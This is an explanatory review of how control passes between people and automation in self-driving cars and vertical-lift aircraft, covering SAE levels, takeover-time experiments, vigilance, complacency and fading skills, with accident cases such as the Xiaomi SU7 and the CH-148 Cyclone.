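# Handing Control Between People and Automation in Self-Driving Cars and Vertical-Lift Aircraft: What Training and Interface Design Can Do

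## What a handoff is and who must be ready to take over

Many new cars can steer and hold their speed on a motorway, and a new class of aircraft relies on computers to manage the change from hovering to winged flight. Neither kind of automation works in every situation, so most of these vehicles still need a person who can step in. A handoff is any transfer of a control task between a person and automation, in either direction. A takeover is a handoff in which the person resumes control.

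On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its driver-assistance system controlling steering and speed. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. The system warned of an obstacle and began to brake. About a second later, the driver took over, turning the wheel 22 degrees to the left and applying 31% brake pressure, according to Xiaomi's timeline, reported by Carscoops. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, and all three people in it died. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives the final interval as two seconds in one passage and three in another.

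On 23 July 2011 a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter left an oil-production vessel off Newfoundland with two pilots and five passengers. The captain engaged an autopilot mode meant to fly the climb, but the nose was already rising. Nine seconds later the airspeed fell below 50 knots, the lower limit for that mode, and the autopilot disconnected with a caution light and a sound. The nose rose to 23 degrees and the helicopter sank through cloud towards the sea. The captain stopped the descent 38 feet above the water, 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Inadvertent Descent During Departure* found no sign of a malfunction. It records that the first officer called out the deviations but never took the controls, believing that doing so would probably make matters worse.

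Whether training can make such moments safe depends on more than the driver, as the SU7 crash shows. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second. Suppose a driver loses one second and then brakes as hard as a dry road allows, at roughly 8 m/s². If the barrier is two seconds away at the warning, the car hits it at more than 80 km/h. If it is three seconds away, the impact speed falls below 40 km/h. Training in hard braking could therefore have helped a great deal with three seconds' warning, but rather little with two. More time does not by itself make a handoff safe, however, since the helicopter crew had more than ten times as long as the driver and still came within five seconds of hitting the water.

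### Driving states and the kinds of handoff

Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, built a framework for cars from three tasks: steering, controlling speed and monitoring the road. A driving state is defined by who is doing each task at a given moment. They represent the driver's monitoring as a number, alpha, from 0 (no attention to the road, as in sleep) to 1 (full awareness of the situation).

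| State | Steering | Speed | Driver's monitoring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Full (alpha = 1) | Manual driving |
| 2.1 | Driver | Automation | Full | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2.2 | Automation | Driver | Full | Automated steering alone |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Full | Driver watches the road throughout |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Partial (between 0 and 1) | Driver looks up from a phone now and then |
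| 5 | Automation | Automation | None (alpha = 0) | Driver asleep |

A transition is a change from one state to another. Some transitions move a control task between driver and automation. Others change only the monitoring and are easy to miss. For example, a driver who picks up a phone goes from State 3 to State 4 without touching a pedal or a button. Changes in monitoring affect what the driver must do when asked to take over. From State 3 the driver only needs to resume steering and speed control, while from State 5 the driver must also work out what is happening on the road.

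Lu and colleagues sort control transitions by who starts them, who has control afterwards and whether they have to happen. A driver may choose to switch off cruise control, or may have to because the automation has failed without warning. A driver may also choose to hand control to the automation, or have to because of sudden illness. Lu and colleagues count all transitions started by the automation as mandatory, because the automation is following a rule in its software. Examples include emergency braking, where the automation takes control, and the takeover request, a signal for the person to resume control. Some traffic-jam assistants also return control to an inattentive driver by disengaging once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds.

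On this analysis, the risk is greatest when one party starts the transition and the other must take control, because the receiving party may be unprepared. Real events do not always fit these categories. An AFP report in Space Daily (2025) describes the SU7 as handing control to its driver, whereas KrASIA describes the driver as taking it.

Handoffs can be planned or unplanned. A planned handoff is predictable for both the person and the automation, such as one at the end of the motorway stretch on which a system works. An unplanned handoff follows a fault or an obstacle. A planned handoff can still be mandatory. The driver has to take over at the end of the motorway, even though the car can announce this minutes ahead. Handoffs can also be complete or partial. A driver who takes the wheel while the automation still controls the speed has made a partial takeover, from State 3 to State 2.1.

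In shared control, person and automation act on the same control at the same time. Lu and colleagues represent this with a switch and a weight for each party. In simplified form, the command that reaches the steering is

$$u = S_d K_d u_d + S_a K_a u_a$$

where $u_d$ and $u_a$ are the commands of driver and automation, each switch $S$ is 0 or 1, and each weight $K$ sets how strongly that party's command counts. In an ordinary handoff one switch goes off as the other comes on. Shared control leaves both on and varies the weights, as when a steering wheel pushes gently back towards the lane while the driver holds it.

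Both switches can also be off. Lu and colleagues do not count this as a driving state, because nobody is driving. If the situation is dangerous, the automation may then attempt a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is a pre-programmed action such as stopping the car.

### What SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4 ask of the person

Driving states describe what people actually do, while the better-known levels of driving automation set out what they are supposed to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines these levels from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, with automation that can drive wherever a human can. A newer edition (SAE International, 2026) keeps the same range. Three of the levels matter most for handoffs.

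At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout. According to the SAE table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must resume the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary. The car is not required to give a warning. *Transformational Autonomy and Personal Transportation*, a comparison of cars and small aircraft by the NASA and General Motors engineers Goodrich, Nickolaou and Moore, likens Level 2 to the autopilots that aeroplanes have carried for decades. Both relieve the operator of a tiring manual task, but they have too little information about the surroundings for the operator to stop watching.

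At Level 3 the automation monitors the road, but only in the operating conditions (roads, speeds and weather) it was designed for. The driver may look away and do something else, but must remain receptive to a takeover request and respond in good time. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user". The request must come early enough for an inattentive person to get ready. Goodrich and colleagues cited research that put the necessary lead time at around five seconds on highways, though later experiments have complicated that figure.

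At Level 4 the automation must handle its own failures and limits, again within set conditions, and safety never depends on anyone taking over. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) identifies this fallback as the main difference between Levels 3 and 4. The difference is not absolute, because SAE International's release on the 2021 edition allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people inside a Level 4 car. SAE allowed no intermediate levels, and the chair of its committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus".

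The SU7's system is Level 2. *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025) notes that drivers using such systems must keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert, and that the car had issued alerts earlier in the trip because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. In principle, then, the warning before the crash was an extra aid for a driver who was already watching the road. The published data do not show whether the driver was in State 3 or State 4 when the warning came. A Level 2 system is safe only if its driver stays in State 3, and automation tends to erode both the attention and the skill that this requires.

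### Powered lift, eVTOLs and indirect flight control

A powered-lift aircraft takes off and lands vertically and uses wings for lift in cruise. An eVTOL is an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Many aircraft are both, but a turbine-driven tiltrotor is powered lift and not electric, and a wingless electric multicopter is an eVTOL but not powered lift. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) describes two related designs from the American manufacturer Beta Technologies. The CX300 is an electric aeroplane that needs a runway, and the A250 adds four propellers for vertical flight.

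Such an aircraft has to change its source of lift in mid-air, from propellers to wings after take-off and back before landing. *Volz Servos contributes to Vertical's eVTOL two-way piloted transition milestone* (sUAS News, 2026), a supplier's press text, reports that a test pilot at Vertical Aerospace, another manufacturer, flew a full-scale prototype through both changes in one flight in April 2026. Electric and hybrid aircraft flew trial missions in about a dozen American states that year, but AIN reported on 1 December that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not yet granted any eVTOL type certification, the design approval that commercial service requires. There is therefore no record of air-taxi handoffs in daily service, and most of the evidence has to come from simulators, test flights and conventional helicopters such as the S-92A.

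In a traditional light helicopter, the pilot's levers move the rotor blades through mechanical links. With indirect flight control, the pilot commands a motion, such as a climb or a turn, and a computer calculates how to move the rotors and control surfaces to produce it. Indirect control is more or less necessary in an aircraft with several lift propellers, a wing and a tail, because nobody could set each motor by hand while also flying the approach. It reduces the pilot's workload, but it also makes the aircraft's response depend on software rules that the pilot cannot see and may never have encountered in training.

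In 2020 a Canadian military helicopter, a CH-148 Cyclone, was turning at low altitude to approach its ship while its flight director, an automatic function that was holding an airspeed, remained engaged. The crew were overriding it by hand, which made this a partial handoff in which the pilot moved the controls while the software still acted to hold the airspeed. In that combination the control software left the pilots unable to correct the helicopter's pitch, and it hit the water, killing all six people on board. Government of Canada's *Flight Safety Investigation Report for Stalker 22 Accident* (2021) found that crews commonly overrode the flight director by hand, and that the cockpit indication may not have drawn enough attention to the engaged mode. The system met its specifications, according to Government of Canada's *CH148822 Cyclone*. The Canadian air force's director of flight safety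 said, in Vanguard Canada's *Airworthiness Investigative Authority releases report on Stalker 22 accident*, that neither the manufacturer nor the airworthiness authorities nor the aircrew had known of the behaviour beforehand.

Drivers are in a similar position but have less preparation. The SU7's manual lists construction materials among the things its collision warning may miss, but an engineer quoted by KrASIA said most drivers do not remember such lists on the road. Drivers also have no colleague beside them, unlike the crews of the S-92A and the Cyclone. Manufacturers are designing the leading air taxis for a single pilot too. In both cars and these air taxis, one person is responsible for automation that somebody else built and must judge when it is about to fail without seeing its internal workings.

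Cars and aircraft differ most in what happens if the person who should take over does nothing. Goodrich and colleagues point out that a car can usually get from cruising speed to a reasonably safe stop at the roadside in well under a minute, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent option.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Claims that a handoff is safe can mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

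The most modest claim is that the average takeover succeeds. A typical experiment measures takeover time, from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action, and compares it with the time budget, from the request until the automation can no longer handle the situation. If drivers need three seconds on average and have seven, the average takeover succeeds, provided they also control the car well. The SU7's driver was fast by this measure, which shows that speed alone is little evidence of a successful takeover.

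A stronger claim is that even the rare slow takeover succeeds. Testing it requires knowing the share of takeovers that exceed the time budget or go wrong in some other way. If that share is one in a hundred, a fleet that issues a million takeover requests a year will have ten thousand failures, however good the average is. Small experiments provide little evidence about this share. If all sixty drivers in a study take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be up to about 5%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials).

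The most demanding claim is that the whole system stays safe even when the takeover fails. A simple product shows what this involves:

$$\text{harm per kilometre} = r \times p \times h$$

Here $r$ is the number of takeovers needed per kilometre, $p$ the chance that a takeover fails, and $h$ the average harm when it does. Training mainly lowers $p$, better automation lowers $r$, and a good minimal-risk manoeuvre lowers $h$. For example, suppose two hypothetical cars need takeovers equally often. In the first, 1% of takeovers fail and half of those failures end in a crash. In the second, 5% fail, but the car then stops by itself and only 1% of failures end in a crash. The second car has a tenth as many crashes, even though its drivers fail five times as often. The product underestimates the risk when $r$, $p$ and $h$ rise together. Heavy rain, for example, can blind the sensors, slow the driver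 and make stopping dangerous all at once.

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, had something like this last meaning in mind in a talk summarised in the Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). She said her field has often accepted having a human supervise a machine, and then argued over the interface, the training and the procedures. She wanted to ask first whether that arrangement is right. For cars there is at least one practical answer, since a car that can stop safely depends less on its driver. If a pilot fails to respond, an aircraft's automation has to keep flying and then land, so it must be almost as capable as the pilot.

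## What happens in the seconds after a takeover request

The SU7's driver acted quickly and still crashed. The first movement of the wheel or brake is only one step in a takeover. Before making it, the driver has to notice the request, look up, get hands and feet to the controls, understand the scene and choose what to do. The driver then has to complete the manoeuvre and settle into steady driving.

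### From the signal to steady driving

Suppose a driver is typing on a phone while a Level 3 car drives at 120 km/h. The car sounds a chime and shows a symbol on the dashboard. The driver has to notice these signals, recognise them as a request to take over, and look at the road. In *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested 80 students in a driving simulator and found that they took an average of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to look at the road after the request, depending on the conditions. At 120 km/h, a car covers 28 to 44 metres in that time.

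Meanwhile the driver has to put the phone down, reach for the wheel and find the pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the signal, especially when the arms had far to move.

Even so, the hands can reach the wheel well before the driver understands the situation. The signal alone is enough to start the movement. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready barely changed from one scenario to another. To understand the scene, the driver has to find the hazard, judge how fast the gap is closing, and check whether the next lane is free and whether anybody is coming up behind. Hands on the wheel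 are therefore weak evidence that a driver knows what is in the next lane.

How much the driver needs to understand depends on the action. Seeing the obstacle may be enough for braking, but a safe lane change also requires knowing about the traffic beside and behind. Du and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues that fits this. In it, a more demanding reading task made takeovers slower and worse when the driver had to steer, but not when the driver had to brake.

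The steps overlap. A driver may check a mirror while reaching for the wheel, or brake first and then decide what else to do. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake pedal but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. The last step, stabilisation, is complete only when the driver has dealt with the hazard and is driving normally by hand. Researchers often stop measuring before then. Du and colleagues, for example, stopped when the car reached the edge of the next lane, left the bend or passed the roadworks.

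### How researchers measure time and quality

To measure takeover time, researchers have to decide what counts as the first deliberate control action. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, the usual threshold is a steering-wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Du and colleagues used a 1% change in pedal position instead, and other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* describes a scheme that treats the return of hands and feet to the controls as the start of the takeover rather than the end. Average takeover times therefore differ between experiments partly because researchers define takeover time differently.

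The time budget is the distance to the obstacle or system limit divided by the car's speed, assuming that the car keeps to its speed and lane. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate in their review, researchers recommended budgets ranging from about 5 to 15 seconds. They tested different situations and used different criteria for a good outcome.

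There is no agreed measure of takeover quality, and the same review lists 38 indicators. One of the most common is the minimum time to collision. At any moment,

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap to the obstacle}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

and researchers record the smallest value that occurs during the takeover. Another is the maximum acceleration, which combines braking or speeding up with sideways force:

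$$a_{\max} = \max_t \sqrt{a_{\text{long}}^2 + a_{\text{lat}}^2}$$

A high value means a violent manoeuvre. Researchers also record how far the car wanders in its lane and whether it crashes. These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes very hard may keep a long time to collision with the obstacle ahead but leave the driver behind very little time to react.

### What makes takeovers slower

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is several years old but remains a useful baseline. It pooled 129 experiments from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants, and covers 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation among these averages, not among individual drivers within an experiment.

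The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks were so different. In one experiment, participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown and they took almost 20. To isolate single causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
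|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s (few studies) |
| Surrounding traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s (few studies) |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
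| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

Holding something seems to delay a driver's takeover more than watching something does. Holding a phone added over a second to takeover time, whereas a hands-free visual task added less than a third of a second. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions with caution, taking over promptly even when there is no need to hurry.

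Drivers with a longer time budget take longer to take over because they first check the mirrors or adjust their position, not because they are less able to respond. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of a calm takeover. The measured time reflects both how fast drivers can act and how fast they think they need to.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit, with 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), gives the details. The car asked for a change of control every 30 to 45 seconds, and drivers could wait until they felt it was safe. The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds when drivers had nothing else to do and 6.06 seconds when they were reading a magazine. The slowest takeovers took 25.8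 and 21.0 seconds respectively. The median times for handing control to the automation were 4.2 and 4.4 seconds.

Part of the delay came from the equipment, because drivers had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console. The figures therefore measure how long unhurried drivers took with that particular control, not the fastest they could have responded. Even so, they show why designing for a typical driver is a problem, since allowing only the median time would leave half of all takeovers short of time.

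### Equal takeover times, unequal quality

In Du and colleagues' experiment, each of the 80 students went through eight takeovers, for example at roadworks, behind a swerving vehicle or on a bend with no lane markings. Until each request came, they did a memory task on a tablet, saying whether each picture in a sequence matched the previous one (the easy version) or the one before that (the hard version). The time budget was 4 or 7 seconds, and the oncoming lane was either empty or busy. For each time budget, the table shows the range of averages across the four combinations of task and traffic.

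| Measure | 4-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.20–2.32 s | 2.11–2.43 s |
| Time until eyes were on the road | 0.84–1.33 s | 1.00–1.30 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 3.2–3.7 m/s² | 2.4–2.8 m/s² |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.2–1.5 s | 2.7–3.3 s |

The time budget, the memory task and the traffic had no significant effect on takeover time. But drivers with the short budget manoeuvred more violently and came much closer to a collision. A driver who acts after 2.3 seconds has 4.7 seconds left from a 7-second budget, but only 1.7 from a 4-second one.

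When the oncoming lane was busy and the time budget short, the harder version of the memory task delayed drivers' first look at the road but barely changed when they acted. Drivers doing the easy version looked up after 0.84 seconds and acted after 2.20, while those doing the hard version looked up after 1.33 seconds and acted after 2.23. With the hard version, drivers had therefore seen the road for about 0.9 seconds before acting instead of 1.4, a difference that takeover time alone would not have shown.

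The table may even understate the danger of the short budget. Du and colleagues treated the minimum time to collision as missing whenever a car crashed or ran off the road, so that average excludes the worst takeovers.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, asked what underlies the different measures of takeover performance. In their simulator, 57 drivers had 7 seconds to steer around a crash on a motorway, and the analysis covers 466 takeovers. The researchers first used machine-learning models to predict ten measures of time and quality from the drivers' characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added data on situation awareness, on spare capacity (the driver's capability minus the demands of the task), or on both, and checked how much the predictions improved.

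Situation awareness was most useful for predicting the early, almost automatic steps. It reduced the error by 9 to 10% in predicting when drivers would look at the road or press the switch for manual control, while spare capacity added little. For takeover time, spare capacity reduced the prediction error by 12%, compared with 6% for situation awareness. Spare capacity also improved predictions of maximum steering angle, acceleration and braking by 10 to 14%, but situation awareness did not improve them significantly. Neither helped predict the minimum time to collision.

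This fits the idea that a driver can finish the first steps quickly and still lack the capacity for the later ones. It does not prove that low spare capacity causes rough takeovers, because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, and a driver who had just swerved badly would probably give a lower rating.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the average

An invented example shows how average times relate to failures. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget covers about 233 metres. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail on the slow side. Let the median be 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.5. That spread is realistic, since the standard errors in Du and colleagues' experiment imply roughly the same value. The share of takeovers that exceed a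 budget $B$ is

$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln B - \ln 2.7}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 7 seconds this gives 2.8%.

Those are only the drivers who have done nothing by the time the car reaches the obstacle. Others act within the budget but too late to stop. Braking as hard as possible on a dry road, at 8 m/s², a car needs about 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h. A driver who relies on braking alone must therefore start within 4.9 seconds of the request, and 11.5% do not. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects both figures.

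| Illustrative case | No action within the budget | Too late to stop by braking |
|---|---|---|
| Median 2.7 s, spread 0.5, budget 7 s | 2.8% | 11.5% |
| Median reduced to 2.2 s | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Spread reduced to 0.4 | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Budget extended to 10 s | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Reducing the spread of takeover times lowers the mean by only 0.13 seconds, from 3.06 to 2.92, which is too small a difference for most experiments to detect. But reducing the spread also prevents more than two thirds of the cases in which the driver fails to act in time. A training course or a new display could therefore prevent many failures while hardly changing the average. It could also improve the average by making quick drivers quicker, without helping the slow drivers who are most likely to crash.

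The extra three seconds, which come from the car, help more than either improvement in the drivers. However, the review by Liang and colleagues describes an inverted U, in which outcomes first improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

Real takeover times may have a fatter tail than a lognormal curve predicts. In Eriksson's simulator data, the median takeover time without a reading task was 4.57 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned 1.6 seconds. A lognormal curve fitted to those figures would put the chance of a 25-second takeover below one in a billion, yet one occurred in roughly 300 takeovers. These drivers were in no hurry, so their times are only loosely comparable to those in an emergency, but they show that a curve fitted to ordinary takeovers can badly underestimate how often very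 slow ones occur.

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times, so conditions that slow drivers down on average also tend to make their takeover times vary more. They still declined to recommend a safe time budget, because accidents may come from extreme cases that averages don't show, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Simulators, alert volunteers and repeated requests

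Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Eriksson repeated the simulator study on English motorways with 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S, and the median takeover time fell from about 4.6 seconds to 3.1. The slowest took 15.4 seconds. The sorted times from road and simulator had a correlation of 0.97, but sorting two sets of skewed data from fastest to slowest almost guarantees a high correlation. It is also unclear whether being on a real road made people faster, because the Tesla's drivers had completed extra training, were responsible for supervising the car and could take over by braking or steering, without having to find a button on a tablet.

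Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from their test cars. These took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about simulators, but the drivers' attention may explain the difference just as much. Eriksson cites a Google figure of 0.84 seconds, which came from professional test drivers.

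Volunteers in simulators are also more alert than many future users will be. Du and colleagues' participants had been doing the memory task for about 90 seconds when the request came, and Liang and colleagues' participants had been in automated mode for 30 to 60 seconds. On a long journey, a driver could have been watching a film for an hour or be half asleep. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which some participants could sleep in a reclined seat. They had 30 seconds to take over, compared with the common budget of 7 seconds.

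Volunteers also know that a request is coming. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, and the second takeover was about a second faster than the first. An owner whose car rarely needs help may drive for months before the first real request. The first takeover in an experiment is a better guide to that driver's response time than the average of eight takeovers.

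Published average takeover times leave out some failures. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers (about 3%) in their experiment with 57 drivers, because the participant had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the switch that enabled manual control. Those exclusions were reasonable for the study's purpose, but on a real road, a driver who forgets the switch has not taken over.

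## Why automation weakens the person who must take over

A driver whose car rarely needs help is likely to be less ready to take over when it does. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before such cars existed. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her "ironies" are cases in which automation has the opposite effect to what its designers expect.

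Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. This removes the easy parts of the operator's job and leaves the hard tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, along with two new ones, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The operator also gets much less practice, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of watching, the expert may perform like the novice. A takeover also demands more skill than normal running, because it usually comes when something has already gone wrong.

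The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to act at once must decide with very little information, as a driver who has 7 seconds to take over must do every time.

Bainbridge's remedies included regular hands-on work and simulator practice. But her argument combines several weaknesses, and practice cannot reach all of them equally well.

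### Fading vigilance and misplaced trust

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Citing laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. Greenlee and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, expected vigilance to decline in the same way among people watching the road from a simulated automated car. Rice University's *Warning* (2019) describes a follow-up experiment in which participants had to tell cars stopped dangerously at junctions from cars stopped safely. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first 10 minutes, the success rate was at best about 88%.

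Casner and Schooler's *Vigilance impossible* sets out a common explanation for why attention fades, which is that sustained watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. If that is right, training has little to offer. It can teach drivers that their attention will fade, and perhaps persuade them to take breaks, but it cannot make them able to concentrate for longer.

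Misplaced trust, or complacency, is a different problem, because the person could keep watching but sees no need. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. Since the constant level was low for some of them, even mediocre automation may make people complacent if it is predictable.

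Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied trust on a Swedish test track. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo, though not on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to react.

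In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. Only one of them steered before the car braked. More than a third had looked away from the road for over 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, and reminders appeared whenever drivers looked away for too long. Sixteen people read a two-page manual on the car's limitations and their own responsibility. Five of them hit the bag. All five had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds, and none had their hands on the wheel. On average, they rated their trust that the car could handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among those who avoided the bag. One of the five had been about to steer but expected the car to do it.

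Another 60 people attended a class about a week before their drive that explicitly taught them the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half of them also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still crashed, compared with 31% of the people given the manual, a difference that means little in groups of this size.

The reminders mostly stopped the long glances away from the road, but many drivers still believed that the car would act. Some said that hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, so the crash rate may be higher than it would be on real roads. Nobody had rehearsed the manoeuvre, so the result is also stronger evidence against instruction than against practice. Training could plausibly correct drivers' trust by letting them experience the particular failure they need to expect. Experiencing a different failure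 may not be enough. In the second experiment, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and almost a third of the drivers still hit the bag.

### Losing track of the situation and the mode

A driver may also fail because they don't know what is going on. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone who is given a route can accept it without working through the alternatives, as they would have to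 if they were choosing it themselves.

The meta-analysis *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks while using automation had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. On one drive, participants only had to watch the road and read words on overhead signs. On the other, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to resume control and left their lane more often.

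Training might teach drivers to scan the road efficiently after a takeover request, which can shorten the search. But drivers still have to observe the traffic around the car at that moment to know, for example, whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

Mode confusion is a narrower loss of awareness, in which the person is mistaken about what the automation is set to do. Endsley gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as intended. Drivers can also be confused about the mode. After the silent failures that Merat and Louw describe, drivers who had been doing the search task moved their eyes more erratically,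 presumably between the road and the dashboard display that showed whether the automation was on.

Training can address mode confusion fairly well when there are few modes and their behaviour is known. It could not have prepared the Cyclone crew for software behaviour that even the manufacturer did not know about. If two modes look alike on the display, even a well-trained pilot has to remember the difference during a busy approach.

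### Fading skills and surprise

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether years of automation had eroded airline pilots' skills. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a high-quality simulator with varying amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off.

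Their hands had forgotten little. Without either aid, they went off course on only 1 of 48 course assignments during the arrival. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, which is not a significant difference. The pilots had much more trouble when they also had to navigate without the flight computer, using older radio beacons:

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
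|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots still knew how to operate the equipment. They made errors because they did not keep checking where they were and what came next, and only one completed the whole exercise without an error. Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also arise because weaker navigators are more prone to daydreaming.

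Training can address loss of skill more directly than it can address the other causes. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing on basic instruments, and found that the pilots' level of practice and training significantly affected their performance. Casner and colleagues add that pilots must master a skill initially if they are to retain it. Bainbridge had the same concern about plants whose operators had once run them by hand, because the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Today's drivers learned to drive manually, but a teenager whose first car does most of the driving may never develop the skills that refresher courses assume.

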